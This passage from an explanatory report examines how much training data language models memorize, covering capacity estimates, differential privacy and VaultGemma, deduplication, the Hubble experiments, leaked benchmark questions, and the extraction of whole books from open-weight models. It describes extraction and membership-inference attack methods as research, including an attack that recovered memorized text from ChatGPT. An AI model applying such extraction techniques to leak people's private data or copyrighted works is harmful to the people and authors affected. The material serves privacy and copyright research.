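Part of the analysis favors developers, because more data of the same kind can reduce the need to memorize. As the number of examples from each subpopulation grows, a model must store less about particular examples. With a hundred forms from one clinic, for instance, it doesn't need any one patient's details. But those forms don't reduce the need to memorize a form from another clinic that appears only once.

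### How much a model has room for

The best theoretical case for dilution starts from storage capacity. Public Knowledge made a simple version of this case by comparing the size of Stable Diffusion's weights with the size of its training set. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information a model's weights can hold instead of relying on file sizes.

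They measured memorization as the number of bits a trained model saves in describing a text, beyond what knowledge of general patterns would save. To rule out general patterns, they trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token came at random from a list of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, for a total of 704 bits per string. A model can predict such a string better than chance only if it has memorized something about it.

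Morris and colleagues then increased the number of strings. The models memorized small data sets completely. As the data grew, the total amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (another word for a weight). A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, held about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 of the random strings. Doubling the parameters' numerical precision raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

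The same figure can be applied to a large language model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the model | 70 billion × 3.6 bits | 252 billion bits |
| Capacity per training token | 252 billion ÷ 15 trillion | about 0.017 bits |
| Information in a 100,000-token novel | 100,000 × 2 bits | 200,000 bits |
| Share of capacity that the novel needs | 200,000 ÷ 252 billion | about 0.8 millionths |

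If text carries about 2 bits per token that can't be predicted from general patterns, this model can store less than 1 percent of its 15 trillion tokens of training data. Developers are therefore right that it cannot have memorized most of that data. But it could still hold more than a million novels if it stored nothing else. The piano tuner's phone number takes about 33 bits, roughly the capacity of nine parameters.

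Two numbers in this calculation are uncertain. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their result to a model with 70 billion parameters means extrapolating 3,500-fold. The figure of 2 bits per token is an assumption, and the true value varies with the text and how well the model predicts it.

Other estimates of capacity are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a method like Morris and colleagues' to random labels in a different family of models and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. Even at 0.78 bits, the novel would need less than four millionths of the larger model's capacity.

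Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text, and these results are the better evidence for dilution. The models memorized less of each sequence as the training set grew. Once the set was large enough, they completed sequences from it no more often than sequences outside it, so general prediction could explain every successful completion.

The researchers removed every duplicate from this text, however, and limited their conclusion about membership inference in modern models to "the average datapoint." Commercial training sets are less thoroughly deduplicated, and a famous novel that recurs in one may take up far more than an even share of the model's capacity. The model could average 0.017 bits per token while storing 2 bits for every token of that novel and almost none for billions of other pages.

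The capacity argument also depends on which kind of scale a developer means. More training data reduces the capacity available per token, while more parameters increase it. A claim that "larger" models memorize less is therefore incomplete unless the developer says which has grown. Controlled training experiments can measure the two effects separately.

### A guarantee that covers every item

To protect the piano tuner, a regulator needs a limit that applies to her page however unusual it is, and differential privacy provides one. *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* describes it as protection even against an adversary who knows the entire data set except for one bit of information about one person.

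The definition compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single unit, such as one person's data. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard form. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes O,

P[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Adding one unit to the data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Lower ε and δ give stronger protection. The limit also covers anything people later do with the trained model, including prompting it.

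A model that has learned only the length of phone numbers has a one in ten billion chance of producing the piano tuner's. If ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 in ten billion, adding her page to the training data can raise that chance to at most about 8.5 in ten billion, since e² is about 7.4. A model that has memorized the number produces it with a probability of about 0.9. This reassurance rests entirely on reasoning and is sound if the developer has implemented the procedure correctly and her page counts as one unit.

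The usual procedure, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training in three steps:

1. For each example in a batch, the program computes the adjustment to the weights that would improve the prediction of that example.
2. It shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a fixed limit, which researchers call clipping.
3. It averages the adjustments, adds random noise and updates the weights.

Larger data sets help because they allow larger batches, in which each example has less effect on the average. One clipped example can shift the average of a batch of 1,000 by at most a thousandth of the limit, and that of a batch of a million by at most a millionth. If the data set has grown in the same proportion as the batch, a thousandth as much noise is enough to hide the example, and the model learns more accurately with the same privacy guarantee. McKenna and colleagues found that increasing only the data or only the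 computing power brings diminishing returns, whereas increasing both reduces the noise consistently.

The intuition behind the dilution claim is correct for differentially private training, because clipping limits each example's influence and noise hides what remains. Ordinary training has no comparable step, so a developer cannot claim this protection merely because its data set is large enough to make private training practical.

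The strength of the guarantee also depends on ε. At ε = 10 the multiplier is about 22,000, and McKenna and colleagues note that ε = 1,000 offers no meaningful formal protection against membership inference. A vendor could call a model trained at either value "differentially private". NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organizations judge such claims.

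The guarantee protects only the unit that the developer has chosen. If the unit is a passage, a person whose details appear in fifty passages has much weaker protection than one who appears in a single passage. McKenna and colleagues advise choosing the unit carefully and note that user data may call for a guarantee that covers everything from one user. Protection weakens quickly with repetition. For k copies of an item, the multiplier can be as high as e^(kε), and the allowance δ grows as well. With ε = 2, the multiplier's upper limit rises from 7.4 for one copy to about 1.2 million for seven. The actual multiplier may be lower, but a limit that high offers little reassurance.

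### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. It was the largest open-weight model trained this way. Google used the same 13-trillion-token data mixture as for Gemma 2, an earlier model trained without differential privacy.

The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the guarantee's parameters as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences, so a 100,000-token novel would fill about 98 of them. It also used some documents up to seven times, though it used those from most sources fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each repeat of a sequence as a separate unit.

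Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact," but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. So VaultGemma could learn who a novel's main characters are if many sequences mention them, but a sentence from the novel that occurs in only one sequence would remain protected.

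Google also tested the model for memorization by prompting it with 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and comparing its output with the next 50. Google found no exact matches and no near matches, which it defined as differing by at most 10 percent. Every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had shown some memorization on this test.

The samples came from across the training data, so the result mostly describes ordinary text. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They had no access to Google's training data, so they could not confirm that it contained these passages. Even if it did, their result is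 consistent with the guarantee, which is weak for text that appears many times.

Privacy protection considerably reduced VaultGemma's performance. Google compared it with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and with Gemma 3, a newer model the same size as VaultGemma. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
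|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible ending to a scene (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concluded that private training now yields models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. Gemma 3's newer training methods may explain some of its difference from VaultGemma. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, included a closer comparison, with a Gemma 2 model that had the same data mixture but twice as many parameters. They had each model write encyclopedia articles and used software to check the individual claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.3 percent for Gemma 2. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, even though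 the Wikipedia articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

The loss was largest on trivia, where a model often needs a fact that few documents mention. Ramesh and colleagues tested this in a small experiment with invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. With ε at 13 or below, GPT-2 learned none of them, even when each fact appeared 60 times in every pass through the data. Their training set was tiny, and differential privacy reduces accuracy more when there is little data, so these numbers do not carry over to VaultGemma. But the result is consistent with Feldman's theorem, which implies that limiting memorization reduces accuracy mainly on rare cases. Differential privacy cannot distinguish the piano tuner's phone number from the date of an obscure battle that also appears on a single page, and a model trained this way will learn neither.

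## Training experiments that vary scale and repetition

Two commercial models usually differ in size, in training data and in how often each text appears in that data, so comparing them can't show which difference affects memorization. To isolate the effect of one factor, researchers have to change it and keep the others fixed. Their experiments partly support the dilution claim. A larger training set reduces memorization of an item if the model's size and the number of copies stay the same, but adding parameters or copies increases memorization.

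### Model size, repetition and prompt length

The one percent figure that Meta and a16z cited comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which was also the first large measurement of these effects. The study tested the four models in the GPT-Neo family, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The largest is better known as GPT-J. All four were trained on the Pile, so differences between them mainly show the effect of size.

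The researchers gave a model some tokens from the training data and let it continue, always choosing the most probable next token. They called a passage extractable if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

Testing the whole Pile would have taken a single graphics processor more than 30 years, so Carlini and colleagues drew samples. They used a random sample to estimate how much of the Pile a model has memorized. Because that sample contained few heavily repeated passages, they built a second one of about 500,000 sequences, with equal numbers at each level of repetition. The percentages memorized in this balanced sample are much higher than for ordinary text and are useful mainly for comparisons.

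In the balanced sample, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points. Larger models also predict text better in general. To test whether this explained the increase, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on other web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent, so general skill at predicting text could explain only a small part of its result.

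The extractable share also rose with the number of copies. Models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times, but they reproduced many that appeared hundreds of times. GPT-J completed 33 percent of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65 percent after a 450-token prompt, so a test with short prompts can miss much of what a model has memorized.

When Carlini and colleagues repeated the work on other model families, larger models again memorized more, but the amounts differed greatly between families. Google's T5 models learn by filling in deleted tokens instead of predicting the next one. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorized 3.5 percent of passages that appeared 100 times in its data, compared with 53.6 percent for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. The training method also mattered in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and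 colleagues, 2026), which found that diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens over several steps, leaked substantially less personal information than next-token models.

The result for Meta's OPT family is more favorable to developers. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. OPT's developers had deduplicated their data, but they had also left out parts of the Pile, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell which explained the difference. Under either explanation, model size alone poorly predicts memorization when the training data differ.

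### What the one percent figure measures

The one percent figure comes from a random sample of 100,000 sequences from the Pile. Given the first 950 tokens of a 1,000-token sequence, GPT-J reproduced the last 50 tokens 7 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. From these and similar results, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1 percent of the Pile is extractable from GPT-J but not from GPT-2 XL.

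This is a minimum because it leaves out every passage that GPT-2 XL can also complete, even though GPT-J may have memorized some of them. It also counts only exact continuations of particular prompts. When the researchers counted output that matched any passage in the training data, not only the expected one, the share of matching outputs for passages with 100 copies rose from 15.8 to 32.6 percent.

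An earlier attack on GPT-2 had produced a far lower minimum. It identified about 600 memorized examples, which Carlini and colleagues put at 0.00000015 percent of the training data. A low rate can result from a weak test, such as this attack, which did not give the model the beginnings of training passages.

One percent of the Pile is about 8 gigabytes, as much text as more than 10,000 novels. Much of the text GPT-J memorized was probably less valuable than novels, since the passages that every GPT-Neo model reproduced were mostly code and repeated documents such as software licenses.

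a16z gave the rate as applying to models trained on deduplicated data, which is wrong for GPT-J. The Pile's developers explain in *The Pile* (2021) that they lacked the computer memory to deduplicate the whole collection and did so only within two of its 22 parts. They also deliberately repeated sources they considered good, up to three times. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), a later version without near-duplicates has 207 billion tokens instead of 300 billion.

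Perhaps a16z meant another result from the same study. Carlini and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers had removed repeated passages from its training data. It reproduced 1.2 percent of passages that had appeared fewer than 35 times in the original data, while a model trained on the original data reproduced 3.6 percent. This result would fit a16z's wording, but the percentages are shares of passages chosen for their repetition, not of all training text. Deduplication did not help with passages that had more than about 100 copies in the original data, probably because the software had missed near-duplicates.

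Carlini and colleagues were much less reassuring about scale than the filings that cited them. They concluded that memorization was more common than researchers had believed and would probably get worse as models grew, "at least without active mitigations." They found that the fairly small models they tested rarely memorized text that appeared only once, but expected models with hundreds of times as many parameters to memorize many passages repeated only a few times.

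### Removing duplicates

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that deduplication reduces copying. They found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used set of web pages. They then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each: one on the original C4, one on a version without near-duplicate documents and one on a version without repeated 50-token passages.

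The researchers then had each model write 100,000 samples without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that fell within passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data. After one pass through the data, the share was 1.9 percent for the model trained on the original data and between 0.1 and 0.2 percent for the models trained on the two deduplicated versions. Removing the repeated passages had made the data set about 7 percent smaller. BSA's claim that more data means less risk therefore fails when the additional data are copies of text already in the data set.

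Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how quickly copying increases with repetition. Models generated passages with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as passages with one. If output were proportional to a passage's share of the data, the ratio would be ten to one. A work's small share of the data is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will reproduce it.

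Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, tested the link between copying and overfitting that OpenAI's 2019 argument depends on. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text, repeating the text many times. They defined the start of overfitting as the first pass after which a model's predictions of new text got worse. By then, the larger models had generally memorized more of the training text than the smaller ones. Their measure of memorization is loose because it counts every token that the model ranks first, including tokens it could have predicted without seeing the text. But the result shows that the usual warning sign of overfitting can come after substantial memorization.

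### The same texts in a larger corpus

A common weakness of studies of naturally repeated text is that repeated text differs from other text in more than its number of copies. In T5's training data, for example, Carlini and colleagues found that passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier to memorize than passages with 159 to 196. Many of the less-repeated passages were mostly blank space. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which texts to repeat.

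In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a set of models for research on memorization. They trained the eight main models, which have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on either 500 billion tokens of web text or a 100-billion-token subset of it. They also inserted other texts into the training data of half the models.

| Concern | Inserted texts | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Passages from popular and little-read books, passages from Wikipedia, and one sentence from each of many pairs with the same meaning | How probable the model finds the passage, and whether it prefers the inserted wording |
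| Privacy | Invented biographies, European court cases, and chats under random usernames | Whether the model can supply or select missing personal details |
| Leaked test questions | Questions and answers from standard tests of language models | Accuracy on those questions |

The researchers randomly assigned most texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Texts with zero copies served as matched controls. To keep the counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 web documents that already contained material to be inserted. Together, the copies made up only 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one.

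Of the two 8-billion-parameter models, the one trained on the larger corpus memorized less. Its memorization also rose more slowly as the number of copies increased, on nearly all tests in all three areas. This is the best evidence for the dilution claim, because the models were the same size and the same texts appeared equally often in their training data. Wei and colleagues concluded that memorization depends on how often an item appears relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend dilution as a safeguard alongside deduplication.

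The safeguard's limits are clearest in the membership inference tests. The table shows how well a simple attack based on the model's error worked on the larger corpus. Each score is the probability that the attack ranks a random inserted text above a random text left out of training, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

| Copies in 500 billion tokens | Book passages, 1 billion parameters | Book passages, 8 billion parameters | Biographies, 1 billion parameters | Biographies, 8 billion parameters |
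|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The attack did little better than guessing on text that appears once, which favors developers. But it recognized 1,000-character book passages almost perfectly in the larger model when they appeared 64 times, even though the 64 copies of a passage made up only about 30 billionths of the larger corpus. This does not mean that the model could recite the passages, because an attack of this kind can succeed before a model starts to copy text exactly.

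Whether a test detects memorization can depend on what it measures. When Wikipedia passages had four copies in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus gave the text a measurably higher probability, but exact reproduction increased only at 16 copies. Wei and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds because better methods might reveal more memorization.

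The results for the biographies also depended on the method. With 16 copies in the smaller corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model selected missing personal details with almost perfect accuracy when the attacker already knew most of the biography, but much less accurately when the attacker knew only the name.

The researchers also trained models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. The 8-billion-parameter model still learned the details. At high repetition, it was better at selecting them from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies. Deduplication software that looks for matching strings would not catch this repetition.

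#### Why later training matters

A larger corpus helps because a model partly forgets a text as it trains on others. Wei and colleagues tested this with models of 1 billion parameters, all trained on 100 billion tokens. When copies of a text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized it. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized the text more than when they were spread throughout training. The amount of data and the number of copies were the same in both cases, so corpus size alone does not determine how much a model memorizes a particular text.

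This also limits how much breadth can protect data that a company adds later. When a company fine-tunes a foundation model by training it further on a few thousand of its own documents, those documents come after the broad data, and there may be little later training in which the model could forget them. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have done little to establish how exact memorization changes with scale in fine-tuned models.

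### How leaked test questions hide overfitting

Developers usually measure a model's general ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Many benchmarks are on the web, so their questions can end up in the training data. Overfitting should show up as a gap between a model's results on its training data and its results on a benchmark. If the model was trained on the benchmark's questions, that gap may disappear even though the model has memorized the answers.

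Lee and colleagues found that 4.6 percent of the examples C4's developers set aside for testing had near-duplicates in the training data. For RealNews, a collection of news articles, the figure was 14.4 percent.

In Hubble, including a question just once in the smaller training corpus was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. This was mostly memorization, because accuracy generally did not improve on similar questions withheld from training. WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell what a pronoun refers to, has pairs of nearly identical questions with opposite answers. After training on one question from a pair, models did worse on the other than on questions unrelated to any they had seen.

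Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured how much benchmark scores rise when test questions appear in the training data. They inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data and withheld 10,000 others. A model with 774 million parameters correctly answered 49 percent of the withheld questions, 65 percent of those that appeared four times in its training data, and 81 percent of those that appeared 12 times. A developer who tested the model only on questions that appeared 12 times would report a score of 81 percent and have no sign that it scored 49 percent on withheld questions.

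A benchmark whose questions didn't leak into the training data doesn't show whether a model has memorized other text. On most standard tests, Wei and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models scored almost the same whether or not they were trained on the inserted texts.

Bordt and colleagues also found strong evidence in favor of large data sets. They inserted questions fairly early in the training of a model with 124 million parameters, then continued with new text. After about 12 billion more tokens, the model had no measurable advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. When they instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained. The more complete forgetting with new text is an argument for breadth.

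The researchers saw similar forgetting in OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Including four copies of each question in the training data raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, but 87 percent of that gain was gone after 13 percent of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that the effect of leaked questions grows with repetition and fades with later training. With 144 copies, it still detected an effect after a comparable amount of further training, though differences between the groups of questions may explain that effect.

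These results may not apply to personal data. Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget random strings and other uniquely identifying information differently from test questions. The Chicago piano tuner's phone number is more like a random string than a test question. Tirumala and colleagues found that models memorized numbers and nouns faster than verbs and adjectives.

### Three variables called "scale"

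As models scale up, the number of copies of each training item often changes along with the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Bordt and colleagues varied each of the three separately and measured how much better a model did on leaked questions than on withheld ones.

| Variable changed | Held fixed | Advantage on leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, from 124 million to 1.6 billion | 7 billion tokens, 4 copies | Rose from 5 to 20 percentage points |
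| Training data, from about 5 billion to 37 billion tokens | 124 million parameters, 12 copies | Fell from 18 percentage points to no measurable advantage |
| Copies, from 4 to 144 | 350 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | Rose from 11 to 51 percentage points |

The directions for parameters and training data fit the earlier capacity estimate.

Developers often increase parameters and data together. The Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. When Bordt and colleagues followed it, the advantage from four copies rose from about 6 percentage points at 124 million parameters to about 16 at 774 million, and was the same at 1.6 billion. The additional data did not cancel the effect of the additional parameters.

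Many developers now use far more data than this rule recommends. For example, Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the recommended amount. Dilution should be stronger in such a model than in one trained according to the rule.

Newer experiments confirm that parameter count affects memorization, but refine the explanation. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters under the same conditions, and the smaller ones memorized less. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), larger models memorized faster even when the data had no patterns to learn, so better general prediction cannot fully explain the effect. Models that had already memorized some sequences also generally needed fewer presentations to memorize new ones. It is unclear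 how far these findings apply to real text, which does have patterns.

Better prediction explains part of what looks like memorization in larger models. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) separated passages that a model had memorized from passages it could probably produce because they resemble common text. Larger models had more extractable passages and more memorized ones, but the memorized share of extractable passages generally fell as model size increased. A count of extractable text can therefore overstate how much more a larger model has memorized.

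Evidence on repetition mostly supports developers' claims when an item is rare in the training data. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models change during training, cites Hubble among the evidence that exact memorization requires substantial repetition. It adds that when a model appears to have memorized something from a single copy, it has often reconstructed a template or a frequent pattern. It also acknowledges "significant and very basic gaps" in what researchers know about how memorization develops.

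A single copy of a text in the training data can still have some effect. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with an adjustable pressure to memorize, and increasing that pressure improved predictions even for text that was not repeated.

BSA's claim that more data means less risk is therefore right for a given item if the model stays the same size and the added data contains no more copies of the item. The second condition is often doubtful. If a developer collects five times as many web pages and finds five times as many copies of a famous speech, the speech's relative frequency is unchanged, and Hubble gives no reason to expect less memorization of it. A broad data set does much more to reduce the risk of memorizing the piano tuner's page, because there is still only one copy of it.

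## Training text recovered from released models and commercial products

The web holds many copies of famous books, both whole and in quotation, and researchers have recovered these books more fully than any other works from the models companies release. A study of 200 books and 14 open-weight models found that most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but one had memorized nearly all of several. A later study recovered most of a Harry Potter novel from three commercial products.

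### Early results on GPT-2, ChatGPT and image generators

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had GPT-2 generate hundreds of thousands of samples, picked out 1,800 that looked memorized, and confirmed 604 of them with OpenAI's help. Some of the recovered passages appeared in only one training document. Larger versions of GPT-2 had memorized more than smaller ones, and the researchers expected memorization to matter more as models grew.

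Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested newer models in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* and found that larger and more capable models were more vulnerable to extraction. ChatGPT at first seemed to have memorized almost nothing, but a different attack recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages from it for about $200 in fees. They concluded that the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot had hidden the memorized text without removing it.

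Image generators can reproduce training images too. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data. They found near copies of about 100 of those images. This rate is very low, even for heavily duplicated images, and supports the developers' case. In smaller experiments, however, models that made better images tended to memorize more.

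None of these studies measured how much of a single long work a model had memorized, which a book's author would want to know.

### Two hundred books in fourteen models

In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues measured how much training text could be recovered from open-weight models. They took 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They chose 100 at random, and the other 100 included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who had sued Meta.

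A random sample of short passages can easily miss a memorized chapter, so the researchers tested each book from end to end. They tested a 100-token passage, moved ten characters forward and tested again. *The Great Gatsby*, with about 271,000 characters, yielded roughly 27,000 overlapping passages. The researchers prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each passage and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires the model to give each token a probability of about 87 percent on average.

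From these results they calculated how much of a book a model can reproduce in pieces, at any chosen threshold τ:

coverage(τ) = characters in at least one continuation with probability ≥ τ / all characters in the book

Coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96 percent at the 0.1 percent threshold for Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. The table gives coverage at stricter thresholds for that book and for *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

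| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

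The 42 percent that the newsletter Understanding AI reported also refers to passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. Testing only whether the model could ever produce a passage would mean using a much lower threshold, which would give a figure more than twice as high.

All three models were trained on both books, but none memorized much of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. At the strictest threshold, the smallest model had slightly higher coverage of it than the largest. Larger models memorize more on average, but size does not predict how much a model memorizes of a particular book.

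#### Low averages and memorized books

Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6 percent of the passages that Cooper and colleagues sampled at random from all of Books3. This supports developers who say that models do not memorize most of their training data. But the same model had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Even if a developer reported the 0.6 percent figure accurately, Orwell's publisher could not use it to learn that the model had memorized the book.

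Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*. At the 0.1 percent threshold, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 1 65B each had coverage below 2 percent for most of them, although coverage exceeded 10 percent for many other books. Coverage was often highest for very popular books, but none of the models had memorized much of two well-known works, the successful play *M. Butterfly* and Graham Greene's *The Third Man*.

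Toni Morrison's *Beloved* fell in between, and its result depended heavily on prompt length. With Llama 3.1 70B, coverage rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. For several books, however, the gains from longer prompts leveled off, and some passages stayed below the extraction threshold at every length.

Coverage also differed between models of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B had coverage of about 49 percent for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly chosen books, compared with 5.8 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B. The Chinese developers of those two models, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have not disclosed whether they trained on Books3, so part of the difference may come from the data. But the researchers saw similar differences for books that were very probably in every developer's training data.

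Within the Llama family, newer models usually memorized more of a given book than older models of about the same size. Meta trained Llama 3 on several times as many tokens as Llama 2, but the extra data did not dilute these books enough to prevent the increase. The larger data set may also have contained more copies of the books, which would fit the Hubble results, but outsiders cannot check this without Meta's training data.

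Comparisons between models can depend on the test. *Memorization* (2025) had Llama models write long continuations and compared the whole output with the whole book. Llama 3 70B reproduced the most text. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced less, but still a substantial amount of popular books. The two models gave similar results in the passage-by-passage test. A model may have stored most of a book's passages and still fail to reproduce them in order.

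Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the models, to check that their method did not count good prediction as memorization. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. In a newer study, Cooper and colleagues calibrate such thresholds more systematically.

A book with high coverage may still be hard for a reader to get out of the model. The test supplies the first half of every passage, so someone using it to copy a novel would already need much of the novel. For passages near the threshold, they would also need about 1,000 attempts per passage and would have no way to tell which one was correct.

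### A whole novel from its first few words

The researchers therefore tried to recover a complete book, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, from Llama 3.1 70B without supplying its text along the way. They gave the model only the first few words of the first chapter and used a search procedure that looks for the most probable continuation. After that, they used the model's own output as its prompt. The model tended to stop at the end of each chapter, so they inserted the next chapter heading.

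The output was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Most differences were in spacing, capitalization and the marks for italics, and the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The procedure involves no random sampling, so the result is reproducible.

The result contradicts the claim that a model keeps only general patterns, at least for Llama 3.1 70B and this book. The researchers supplied only a few words and some chapter headings, and about 300 pages came from the model's weights. Outsiders can also run the model without its developer's permission. Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, recorded 105,029 downloads of it in May 2025.

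Cooper and colleagues call the result an existence proof and say it is not representative of most of the other books they tested. They chose a book and a model for which the passage tests had already shown extreme memorization.

### Copies with small differences

The passage tests counted only exact continuations, so one changed comma excluded a copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counted continuations that differ from the original by at most five edits in 50 tokens, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one token.

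The risk for a passage is then the combined probability of all the continuations that are close enough:

near-verbatim risk = Σ P(continuation | prompt), over all continuations within 5 edits of the original

There are too many of these terms to add up. Allowing two replacements and no other edits would still give more than a trillion possible continuations. Estimating the sum by random sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage. The researchers instead searched for the most probable continuations and added up the probabilities of those that were close enough. This takes about as much computation as 20 samples and gives a lower bound on the true risk.

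For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14 percent chance of producing the exact text and at least a 72 percent chance of producing either the exact text or a near copy. The most probable continuation was a near copy, so checking only that continuation for an exact match would have found no match.

The counting method also has a clear effect across many passages. The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data.

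| What counts as extraction | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Exact copy when the model always picks the most probable next token | 0.61% |
| Exact copy with a probability of at least 0.1 percent | 1.42% |
| Near copy when the model always picks the most probable next token | 1.62% |
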